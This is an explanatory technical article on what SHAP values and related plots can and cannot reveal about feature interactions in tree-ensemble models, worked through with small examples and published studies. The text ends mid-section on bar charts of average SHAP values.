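# What SHAP and other post-hoc explanation tools can and cannot reveal about feature interactions in tree-based models

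## Tree ensembles, feature interactions and Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. It gives each input variable, or feature, a number that shows how far that feature's value moved the prediction above or below the model's average output. SHAP is a standard tool for tree ensembles, which are models such as random forests and XGBoost that combine the outputs of many decision trees. Medicine, finance and many other fields use these models to make predictions from tables of data.

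Tree ensembles predict well partly because they can model interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. SHAP gives each feature a single number, so it divides an interaction's effect among the features involved. People disagree about how much a reader can still learn about interactions from these numbers. Some hold that SHAP plots show interactions well enough when read properly. Others compute interactions from the trained trees with richer post-hoc methods, which are applied after training and do not change the model. Still others prefer to build models in which each interaction is a separate term that readers can inspect.

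### How a tree ensemble predicts

A decision tree passes a case through a series of tests on single features, starting at the root. Each test sends the case left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), the paper that brought SHAP to trees, uses a small example tree that scores a patient's risk of a disease. The root splits on fever, both branches then split on cough, and the leaves hold 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Each of the four leaves receives the same share of the data, so the mean prediction is 20.

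Each leaf of a tree is a rule, written as a product of conditions. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) write each condition as an indicator $I(\cdot)$ that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. One of their examples multiplies three conditions (aged 18 to 33, unmarried and renting), and a person who meets all three has higher odds of frequenting bars and night clubs. In the same notation, the fever-and-cough tree is $80 \cdot I(\text{fever}) \cdot I(\text{cough})$, because its other three leaves have value 0.

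An ensemble is a weighted sum of trees,

$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_{m} a_m f_m(x).$$

A random forest grows large trees separately, each on a random resample of the data and with some extra randomness in the choice of splits, and averages their predictions. Boosting builds trees in sequence. *Generalized Boosted Models* (Ridgeway, 2024) describes a procedure that starts from a constant, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree to the running total, and repeats. With squared-error loss, these errors are ordinary residuals; other losses use a gradient instead. Ridgeway usually aims for 3,000 to 10,000 rounds, which produces too many trees to explain the model by reading them.

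An ensemble is a sum of trees, and a tree is a sum of leaf rules, so features can interact only within the product for a single leaf. If two features never appear on the same path from root to leaf in any tree, the model has no interaction between them. A tree of depth $D$ can therefore have interactions of order at most $D$, where the order is the number of features involved. An ensemble of trees with one split each, called stumps, has only main effects, which are parts of the output that each depend on one feature.

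The cap saves a good deal of computation. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, consider an XGBoost model with two trees of depth 2, one splitting on features 1 and 2 and the other on features 3, 4 and 5. Five features have 31 non-empty subsets, but only ten of them fit inside one tree. Those ten still include the triple of features 3, 4 and 5, which cannot interact because a tree of depth 2 puts at most two features on any path. PlantedML, which develops glex, the R package that grew out of this work, similarly limits the order of the terms it reports to XGBoost's maximum depth, 6 by default, because higher-order terms came out as spurious values close to zero.

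### Interaction as a difference of differences

Take two yes/no features, and write $f(1,0)$ for the output when the first is present and the second absent. With the second feature present, adding the first changes the output by $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$. With the second absent, the change is $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$. The interaction is the gap between the two:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

A value of zero means that the effects add up. For the fever-and-cough tree, the expression gives $80 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 80$. Friedman and Popescu extend the idea to numerical features: two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If they do not interact, the function is the sum of a part that does not depend on the first feature and a part that does not depend on the second. A third-order interaction is a change in the interaction between two features when a third feature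 changes, and its formula has eight terms instead of four.

Two features must share a path to interact, but sharing a path does not guarantee an interaction. Suppose the four leaves held 0, 10, 20 and 30, so that cough adds 10 and fever adds 20 regardless of the other symptom. Both features lie on every path, but $30 - 20 - 10 + 0 = 0$. Rules from different trees can also cancel each other. XGBoost's documentation page *Feature Interaction Constraints* uses "interaction" more loosely, for any features on the same path. By that standard, nearly every deep ensemble has many interactions, including many of size zero.

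Interaction is also different from correlation, though people often confuse the two. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014) wrote *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter to a bioinformatics journal, largely to clarify this. In their example of hospitals assessing fetal health, good ultrasound devices help only if the staff know how to use them, which is an interaction. Hospitals with trained staff also tend to have clean floors, so the two are correlated, but the effect of training does not depend on the floors.

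Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, a paper on trials that test two treatments at once, gives the same four-corner formula for response rates, along with a ratio version. Suppose 10% of patients respond with neither treatment, 20% with either one alone and 40% with both. The interaction is 10 percentage points on the additive scale, but there is none on the ratio scale because each treatment doubles the rate. This matters for boosted classifiers, which typically add up their trees on the scale of log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. An ensemble of stumps has no interactions in its log-odds but will generally have some in its probabilities. Some interactions remain under any order-preserving change of scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper,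 gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another.

### One prediction, the model, or the world

The question of whether features interact may be about a single prediction, the whole model, or the process that generated the data, and the answers can differ.

Suppose a model computes $x_1 x_2$, where the two features are independent and both average zero. The model's predictions then depend entirely on the interaction. In a case where $x_1 = 0$, however, the interaction contributes nothing to the prediction. An explanation of that case could correctly report no interaction, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model has none.

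Anyone can check whether a model contains an interaction, at least in principle, by feeding it chosen inputs and computing the four corners. It is harder to tell whether the interaction exists in the world. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions absent from the true relationship, especially when features are strongly correlated. Chance can also produce them. If two features have only main effects, a tree that splits on one should then split on the other in both branches, with the same effect in each. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that this almost never happens in finite samples, and that random forests make it even rarer by offering each split only a small random subset of the features. A tree therefore "almost always looks as if there were interactions".

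Sometimes the data cannot show whether two features interact. Few hospitals buy expensive ultrasound devices that nobody on the staff can operate, so a dataset may have no cases in that cell of the table. The data then lack one of the four numbers in the formula, but a trained tree still returns a prediction for it. Every method that works from the model alone has to use that prediction, even though no data support it.

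### Functional decomposition

To speak about all the interactions in a model at once, one writes it as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus a term for each pair, each triple and so on:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1, \dots, M\}} f_S(x_S),$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over every set of them, and $x_S$ stands for the values of the features in $S$. The empty set gives the constant, and a set with one feature gives that feature's main effect. This is a functional decomposition. If the trees are shallow, most of the terms are zero.

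The trouble is that the equation has many solutions. Code each symptom as 0 or 1, with $x_1$ for fever and $x_2$ for cough. One decomposition of the fever-and-cough tree is a lone pair term, $80\,x_1 x_2$, with no constant and no main effects. Another is

$$20 + 40\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right) + 40\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) + 80\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

Both decompositions give 80 when the symptoms occur together and 0 otherwise. Fever has no main effect in one, but in the other it moves the score up or down by 20 points. The difference of differences is 80 in both, because main effects cancel out of it. So the presence of an interaction does not depend on the choice of decomposition, but its share of a particular prediction does. For a patient with both symptoms, the interaction contributes 80 points in the version where fever has no main effect and 20 in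 the other.

Choosing between these versions requires a rule. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) describes a well-established one, functional ANOVA, which requires each term to be orthogonal to the terms built on subsets of its features, meaning that their product must average to zero over the data. When each leaf contains the same number of patients, this rule selects the version with main effects. Hiabu and colleagues propose a different rule, based on averaging over features, which connects the terms to a common form of SHAP.

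### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. The players here are features. What the formula needs is a value function $v(S)$, a rule that gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

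with $N$ the set of all $M$ features. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the known features. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In other words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the prediction moves when $i$ appears, and average over every order.

Lundberg and colleagues use the expected prediction given the known features as the value function. Consider a patient with fever and cough. If neither feature is known, the value is the mean prediction, 20. If only fever is known, it is 40, because half of the patients with fever also have a cough. By symmetry, it is also 40 if only cough is known. If both are known, it is 80.

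| Order of revealing | Change due to fever | Change due to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

Each feature gets 30, and $20 + 30 + 30$ gives the prediction of 80. Saabas's older method follows only the order in which the tree splits, so it uses only the table's first row and gives cough twice as much credit as fever. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an even split, which mildly supports the formula, though the symmetry is easy to see in this tree.

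The stronger argument is a theorem that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only the Shapley value meets three conditions at once. The numbers add up to the prediction, a feature that never changes the value function gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the theorem takes the value function as given, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) notes that Shapley values can be computed from any set function.

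Choosing a value function is equivalent to choosing a decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that every functional decomposition has a matching value function that yields the same Shapley values, and that every value function has a matching decomposition. In the version of the small tree with main effects, a patient with both symptoms gets 20 points from fever, 20 from cough and 20 from the pair. Each symptom's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of the pair's 20, which makes 30. The lone pair term $80\,x_1 x_2$ matches a value function that treats an unknown symptom as absent. That function's value is 80 when both symptoms are known and 0 otherwise, so each symptom gets 40. Both results are arithmetically correct, but the first is measured from a baseline of 20 and the second from a baseline of 0.

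### How TreeSHAP avoids the subsets

Computing the formula directly requires a value for every subset of features. To find each value, the algorithm goes through the tree, following the patient's branch where the split feature is known and taking both branches, weighted by their share of the training data, where it is unknown. Lundberg and colleagues give the running time as $O(TL2^M)$ for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and $M$ features. Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets.

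Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes the same numbers in polynomial time. The reason is easiest to see in the notation of *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024). With no features known, a leaf contributes its value times the share of the data that takes each branch on its path. For the leaf with both symptoms, this is $80 \times \frac12 \times \frac12 = 20$. Each feature that becomes known multiplies the contribution by zero if the patient fails any of that feature's tests on the path, and otherwise by the inverse of the shares it replaces. For a patient with both symptoms, fever doubles the 20 to 40, and cough doubles it again to 80. A feature that is not on the path multiplies the contribution by 1 and drops out of the sum, so a leaf at depth $D$ involves at most $D$ features, however many the model has.

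That still leaves up to $2^D$ subsets for each leaf. But the Shapley weight depends only on a subset's size, so the algorithm keeps one running total per size as it descends, rather than tracking each subset. Each new feature on the path takes about $D$ steps to add to the totals. At the leaf, the algorithm removes each path feature in turn to find its contribution, which also takes about $D$ steps per feature. The total is about $D^2$ steps per leaf and $O(TLD^2)$ for the whole ensemble. Lundberg and colleagues timed the algorithm on an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, and one explanation took 0.08 seconds.

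TreeSHAP's result is exact, with no sampling noise, but only for the chosen value function. That function can use either the share of data that follows each branch of the tree or an average over a reference dataset, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different values whenever features are correlated. Speed matters even more for SHAP interaction values, which extend the method to pairs of features. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would take almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary SHAP values and more than three years to compute interaction values.

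Later work has mostly made the same computation faster. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the factor $D^2$ to $D$. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) replaced the running totals with an integral, which they approximated to machine precision using eight fixed evaluation points. On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, their version ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and 3.8 to 58 times as fast for pairs of features. XGBoost has adopted it, according to its *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* release notes.

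## The case that SHAP plots show interactions

Lundberg and colleagues argue that plotting many SHAP explanations together can reveal interactions, though they accept that a single explanation cannot separate an interaction from main effects. Suppose the same blood pressure adds a lot to one patient's predicted risk and little to another's. Something else about the two patients must explain the difference, and a plot of thousands of patients can help identify it.

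### How to read the two plots

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the summary plot and the dependence plot in 2018, using a model of mortality. Their data came from NHANES I, a US health survey of the early 1970s, and covered 9,932 people followed for up to 20 years. The model was an XGBoost version of the Cox proportional hazards model, which is used to study the time until an event such as death. An ordinary Cox model adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of a person's hazard (the rate at which the event occurs) relative to a baseline. Lundberg and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with 7,000 trees of depth 3, and the SHAP values are on the same log scale.

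A summary plot has one row per feature, and each person gets one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, so a dot on the right means that the feature raised that person's predicted risk. Its colour shows the person's value for that same feature, from blue for low to red for high. Dots that would overlap are stacked vertically, so a thick part of a row means only that many people have similar SHAP values. The rows are sorted by total absolute SHAP value, from largest to smallest. In the current library the chart is called a beeswarm plot, and it shows ten features by default, according to SHAP's documentation.

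In the mortality model, age ranked first, and its points changed smoothly from blue to red as the predicted risk rose. Systolic blood pressure had a long red tail to the right because it had a large effect only for a minority of people with high pressure. A bar chart of average importance would not have shown that tail.

A dependence plot shows a single feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Each dot is again one person. SHAP's *NHANES I Survival Model*, a worked example in the library's documentation, explains that flattening a dependence plot onto its vertical axis and recolouring the dots by the feature's value gives one row of the summary plot. The dependence plot already shows that value on its horizontal axis, so its colour can show a second feature.

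### Why vertical spread points to an interaction

Suppose a model has no interactions, so that it is a constant plus one function per feature:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j).$$

Suppose also that the SHAP values are interventional, meaning that the value function averages the unknown features over a reference dataset, without regard to the known values. When feature $i$ becomes known, only its own function changes, from its average over the reference data, $\bar g_i$, to its value for this patient. The change is the same whichever features were known before, so averaging over all orders gives

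$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the patient's other features, so everyone with a blood pressure of 180 gets the same SHAP value for blood pressure, and the dots fall on a single curve. Apart from a constant shift, this is the partial dependence curve, which shows the model's average prediction as one feature changes. So if two people have the same value of a feature but different SHAP values for it, the model must contain an interaction involving that feature. SHAP's *scatter plot*, the documentation for the current version of the dependence plot, explains vertical spread this way.

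The fever-and-cough tree, which predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, makes the pattern easy to see. These are the SHAP values of fever:

| | With cough | Without cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 30 | 10 |
| No fever | −30 | −10 |

On a dependence plot for fever, patients with fever have two different SHAP values, and colouring the dots by cough separates them. Fever raises its SHAP value by 60 among patients who cough and by 20 among the rest. The plot therefore shows that fever interacts with cough, and in which direction. It understates the size of the interaction, because the difference of 40 is only half of the tree's interaction of 80, and SHAP assigns the other half to cough. In the additive version of the tree, where fever adds 20 and cough adds 10, fever's SHAP value is 10 when fever is present and −10 when it is absent, regardless of cough.

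The argument can fail with TreeSHAP's other value function, which is based on branch shares and which the library calls "tree_path_dependent". Suppose the earlier additive tree has fever at the root, and half of the patients have a fever. Of the patients with a fever, 80% also cough, compared with 20% of those without. For a patient who coughs, the path-dependent SHAP value of cough is 3.5 with fever and 6.5 without it, so the dots spread out even though the model has no interaction. The interventional value would be 5 in both cases.

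According to SHAP's current documentation, the tree explainer defaults to the interventional method if the user supplies a background dataset, and to the path-dependent method otherwise. The library's NHANES example has no background dataset, and the 2018 paper also used training shares. So the proof does not strictly cover the best-known example of the argument, especially since blood pressure tends to rise with age. Users can get the guarantee by passing in background data.

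Even then, reading the plot takes some care. Few people share exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so readers must compare dots at nearby values. Trees produce curves with steps, and a steep step between those values can look like vertical spread.

### Blood pressure and age

The dependence plot for systolic blood pressure in the 2018 model shows clear vertical spread. When Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age, they found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. They suggested that high pressure is less surprising in older people, and that it may take years to lead to fatal complications. The same pattern appeared in their 2019 version of the model, which was trained on 14,407 people and 79 features. Many people in that dataset had a reading of 180 mmHg, but its effect on their predicted risk varied with their age.

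To check this reading, they used SHAP interaction values to separate the main effect of blood pressure from its pair effects. The main-effect plot had very little vertical spread left, and the pair effect with age accounted for most of the spread that was removed. This is good evidence that the colouring identified the right partner, but weaker evidence that the model contains an interaction of that size, because the interaction values used the same path-dependent value function as the original plot. That function also produces a nonzero interaction value in the additive tree with correlated symptoms.

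The summary plot alone showed almost none of this. Its blood-pressure row showed the long tail of high-risk people but not that the effect of blood pressure depended on age, because a 35-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same pressure get the same colour. Interactions do spread dots of one colour along a row. This is easiest to see for a yes/no feature such as sex, because in an additive model with interventional SHAP values, all the men would sit at one point and all the women at another. But even then, the row cannot show which feature sex interacts with.

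Lundberg and colleagues found that ordinary SHAP values were not enough to show how the effect of sex varied with age. In the 2019 model, the difference in risk between men and women was largest at age 60. The summary plot showed that men had the higher risk, but because this was true at every age, it was hard without interaction values to see how the gap changed over a lifetime. The case for reading interactions from SHAP plots therefore rests on dependence plots, and on choosing a useful second feature for the colour.

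### How the library chooses the colour

With 79 features, a reader would need 78 coloured versions of each dependence plot to try every possible partner. The library can select a partner automatically. The current function colours all dots blue by default, but if a user passes the full set of SHAP values as the colour, it colours the dots by the feature that, according to SHAP's documentation, "seems to have the strongest interaction effect".

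The function SHAP uses to choose an interaction automatically does not compute interactions. According to SHAP's documentation, it "just bins the SHAP values for a feature along that feature's value", and users who want true interaction values should use XGBoost. The NHANES example likewise includes a note to check that an automatically chosen interaction is really in the model.

The R package shapviz has a similar heuristic in its *potential interactions* function. The function divides people into bins by the feature on the horizontal axis, using 32 bins for 1,000 people. Within each bin, it measures how much of the variation in SHAP values each candidate feature explains. If the user has already computed SHAP interaction values, the function instead ranks candidates by the average size of those values.

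This is a sensible way to search for partners, but it can choose the wrong one because a feature strongly correlated with the true partner will explain much of the same variation. The heuristic also ranks the candidates even when none of them interacts with the plotted feature. SHAP's own example colours the plot by each of the top three candidates, which is safer than relying on the first.

The colours are also easy to overinterpret. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, SHAP automatically chose education to colour the plot for age. The plot shows that being 20 lowers the predicted log-odds more for people with more education. The documentation concludes that 20-year-olds with more education are less likely to reach that income than those with less. This does not follow, because education has its own SHAP value, which could more than make up the difference.

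### Using SHAP to choose terms for a simpler model

One group of medical researchers used SHAP to study interactions in an XGBoost survival model trained on data from 372,808 prostate cancer patients. *Machine learning-based interpretation and visualization of nonlinear interactions in prostate cancer survival* describes how two 40-year-olds can have different SHAP values for age, so that being young improves the predicted outlook of one but not the other. *Computing the Hazard Ratios Associated with Explanatory Variables Using Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that the group then confirmed the nonlinear relationships using Cox models and Kaplan-Meier estimates, which track the share of patients still alive over time. This supports the SHAP plots in general, but not necessarily the interactions, because a nonlinear relationship may be just a curved main effect.

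We can test SHAP more directly by checking whether the interactions it finds improve a model that would otherwise lack them. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues tried this in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data* (November 2026). They used the health records of 220,341 Scottish adults aged 50 or older, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest (a random forest for time-to-event data) and used its SHAP values to recommend changes to an ordinary Cox model. The recommendations were to drop 15 of the 59 candidate features, add nonlinear terms for four, and add interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, loop diuretics and frailty.

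An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026), describes how the team chose interactions. They divided patients into groups and used Wilcoxon tests, which compare two sets of numbers by rank, to check whether a feature's SHAP values differed between groups. Atrial fibrillation, for example, generally lowered the predicted risk for patients under 65 and raised it for older ones. This amounts to a statistical test for the vertical spread in a dependence plot. The test works only if the groups are similar in the feature being tested. Older people are frailer on average, so the SHAP values of frailty would differ between age groups even in an additive model. In a very large sample, the test can also detect differences too small to matter.

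The team measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order of risk. Random ranking would score about 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1. On held-out patients, the revised Cox model scored 0.719 and the original 0.715. The difference of 0.004 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.007, so it was probably real, but it amounts to four more correctly ordered pairs in every thousand.

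Interactions may account for only part of that gain, since the revised model also had nonlinear terms and fewer features. When the team started from all 409 features, they added only two interactions and removed 304 features, and the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722. Most of that improvement probably came from removing features that the original model had overfitted.

The baseline was also easy to beat, because it had no interactions or nonlinear terms. Yan and colleagues also compared their model with a penalised Cox model containing every pairwise interaction, which can find useful pairs without SHAP. That comparison would show whether SHAP adds anything, but the study's abstract doesn't include the result.

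Still, the gain may be small because there was little to find, not because SHAP missed important interactions. In the earlier version, the original Cox model scored 0.805, the revised one 0.815 and the forest 0.820, so the revised model closed two thirds of the gap to the forest. Adding the interactions alone brought the score to 0.811. Forests and Cox models also work on different scales, so some interactions in the forest may disappear on the Cox model's log scale.

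The number of interactions was much less stable than the accuracy gain. The version that Yan and colleagues submitted in June 2026 included 245,614 patients and recommended 221 interactions. The published version has four. The cohort changed between the two versions, so the counts are not directly comparable, but a list that shrinks this much is a poor guide to which features interact in reality.

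One pair of features from a much smaller dataset, an AIDS drug trial, has better support. The earlier version of the falls study used ordinary SHAP values to flag 11 possible interactions there, including one between the count of CD4 immune cells and the Karnofsky score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) applied a method that estimates interactions directly to a random survival forest trained on data from the same trial, and also found that this pair interacted strongly. Since both analyses used the same patients, their agreement is stronger evidence about what the forests learned than about AIDS.

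## What is lost when each feature gets one number

Coloured dependence plots work because each SHAP value contains a share of every interaction that involves its feature. An exact formula for these shares lets us work out what a reader can and cannot recover from the SHAP values.

### The splitting formula

In the functional decomposition that matches a value function $v$, the main effect of feature $i$ is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the change in the prediction when $i$ alone becomes known. The pair term is a difference of differences,

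$$f_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset),$$

and larger groups follow the same pattern with more terms. Adding the constant and every term whose features all belong to $S$ gives back $v(S)$.

Now reveal the features one at a time and follow a single pair term, say the one for age and blood pressure. It contributes nothing until both features are known, so whichever comes second brings in the whole term. Each feature comes second in half of all possible orders, so each gets half of the term. A triple term arrives with the last of its three features, and each of them is last in a third of the orders. A main effect arrives with its own feature. The SHAP value is therefore

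$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac12 \sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac13 \sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \frac1M f_{1 \dots M},$$

where the sums run over the other features. Hiabu and colleagues prove this for interventional SHAP values. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* extends it to any value function that depends only on the values of the known features, and traces the formula to game theory in the 1990s. Each symptom's 30 points in the fever-and-cough example were such a sum: 20 plus half of 20.

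A model with 10 features can have 1,023 terms besides the constant, and SHAP compresses them into 10 numbers. Shallow trees reduce the number of terms, but even with trees of depth 2, the model can have 10 main effects and 45 pair terms.

### Different models with the same explanation

We can compare the fever-and-cough tree with an additive model that starts at 20, adds 30 for each symptom a patient has and subtracts 30 for each one the patient lacks. Each combination of symptoms is again equally common.

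| Patient | Tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 80 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20 |
| Cough only | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 0 | −40 |

Both models have a mean prediction of 20. For the patient with both symptoms, SHAP assigns 30 to fever and 30 to cough in each model. These values don't show that the models respond differently when the symptoms change. If we switch fever from yes to no, the tree's score falls by 80, to 0, and the additive model's falls by 60. If we then switch cough to no, the tree's score stays at 0, while the additive model's falls by another 60.

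*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with three independent features that average zero. The functions $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ both equal 3 when every feature is 1, and all three SHAP values are 1 in both cases. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first function and 2 to the second.

This kind of ambiguity also appears in models trained on real data. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, studied random forests trained on datasets of medical insurance, wine, Californian housing and bike rentals. For each feature in a prediction, Oh compared the effect of placing the feature's value alone into other cases from the training data with its effect in the case itself. If the two effects agreed, Oh labelled the feature "standalone". Other labels covered features whose effect the rest of the case amplified,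 made redundant, switched off or reversed.

Oh then looked for pairs of entries from the same dataset (an entry is one feature in one prediction) whose SHAP values had the same sign and were within 10% of each other. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of these pairs had different labels. In two of the wine predictions, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175. In the first it acted almost entirely on its own, and in the second the other features amplified it.

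The exact percentages depend on Oh's definitions and thresholds, and the analysis kept only the 812 of 3,360 entries that had a noticeable effect and a confident label. Many pairs compared two different features. When both entries were for the same feature, 36% of the pairs differed. But a second test supports the same conclusion. A classifier predicting the label from the SHAP value alone was right 37% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 47% of the time. Splitting the SHAP value into a main effect and an interaction part raised the classifier's accuracy to 76%.

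### Effects that cancel

The terms in the splitting formula can have opposite signs, so a feature can get a SHAP value of zero while having a substantial effect. Hiabu and colleagues show this with the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. The mean of $x_1x_2$ is then 0.3, so the mean output is 0.6. With interventional SHAP, the main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1 - 0.6$ and the pair term is $2x_1x_2 + 0.6$, which gives

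$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - 0.6) + \tfrac12(2x_1x_2 + 0.6) = x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.3.$$

When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the pair term is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. The model still uses $x_1$ here, since changing it from 1 to its average of 0 would raise the output from −1.1 to −0.7.

Kumar and colleagues describe a case where such a zero would matter. An imaginary university gives each applicant a score of $g + d - 2gd$ and admits anyone who scores above zero. Here $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If gender and department are independent and both average zero, the woman's SHAP value for gender is 0, so someone checking her explanation for discrimination would find none.

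Near-cancellation also turns up in a tree trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a tree of depth 3 to predict whether an office was occupied, using the light level and the hour. They examined a prediction for hour 10 with a light reading of 320:

| What is known | Predicted probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| Hour only | 0.25 |
| Light only | 0.40 |
| Hour and light | 0.01 |

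Adding the light level before the hour feature raises the prediction by 0.16, but adding it after the hour lowers the prediction by 0.24. The SHAP value for light is the average of the two, −0.04, so light looks almost irrelevant even though it changes the prediction substantially in either order.

Conversely, a feature can get credit even though changing it would make no difference. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes an example that amounts to a rule that returns 1 if $x_1$ is present together with at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$. Suppose only $x_3$ is present. The rule returns 0 because $x_1$ is missing, whatever the values of $x_2$ and $x_3$. Even so, the Shapley value of $x_3$ is 0.083, because $x_3$ raises the expected output in orders where it appears before $x_1$.

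Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with misleading Shapley values exist for any number of features above two or three. They conclude that Shapley values are a poor foundation for explanations. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which doesn't show how often trained tree ensembles behave this way. They also judge Shapley values by whether a feature could help guarantee the prediction, whereas SHAP measures average changes as features become known. But many people who read a SHAP chart probably want to know what would change the prediction.

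### Summary plots that hide the partners

A summary plot shows thousands of explanations at once, but it can still leave out which features interact. Consider four independent features that are equally likely to be 1 or −1, and two models:

$$A = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4, \qquad B = x_1x_3 + x_2x_4.$$

Each product fits in a depth-2 tree, so both models are small tree ensembles. Neither has main effects, and each feature's SHAP value is half the product it belongs to.

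| Row of the plot | SHAP value in A | SHAP value in B |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $\frac12 x_1x_2$ | $\frac12 x_1x_3$ |
| $x_2$ | $\frac12 x_1x_2$ | $\frac12 x_2x_4$ |
| $x_3$ | $\frac12 x_3x_4$ | $\frac12 x_1x_3$ |
| $x_4$ | $\frac12 x_3x_4$ | $\frac12 x_2x_4$ |

Suppose the data contain one case for each of the 16 possible combinations. In model A, eight cases have $x_1 = 1$ and appear as red dots in the first row. Four of them have $x_2 = 1$ and sit at 0.5, and the other four sit at −0.5. The eight blue dots divide the same way. In model B, $x_3$ instead of $x_2$ determines where the dots go, but the first row again has four red and four blue dots at each position. The same reasoning applies to the other three rows, so the two summary plots are identical.

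Summary plots lose this information because they don't connect the dots that belong to the same case. In model A, they can't show that every case has the same SHAP value for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, a match that would reveal that the two features interact.

A summary plot can also make an additive model appear to have interactions. Lundberg and colleagues note that if a feature's effect changes smoothly with its value, the colours in its row will change smoothly too. But a curved main effect can mix the colours even when there is no interaction. If very low and very high body weight both raise the predicted risk, blue and red dots will appear together on the right.

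A jagged main effect can mix the colours completely. An additive model might add 0.5 for even ages and subtract 0.5 for odd ones, and treat whole-number blood pressure readings the same way. A second model might add 1 if age and blood pressure are both above or both below their medians, and subtract 1 otherwise. If the two features are independent, both models produce rows with dots at 0.5 and −0.5, with every shade from blue to red at each position. The plots would look the same because nobody could see the difference in colour between ages 50 and 51, yet only the second model has an interaction. Real models are rarely this jagged, but trees fit steps rather than smooth curves, and noise in the data can make those steps go up and down.

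### Bar charts of average SHAP values

The simplest SHAP chart has one bar per feature, showing that feature's average absolute SHAP value. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically discard features with small averages.

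Hiabu and colleagues tested these bars on an XGBoost model of the function

$$x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4.$$

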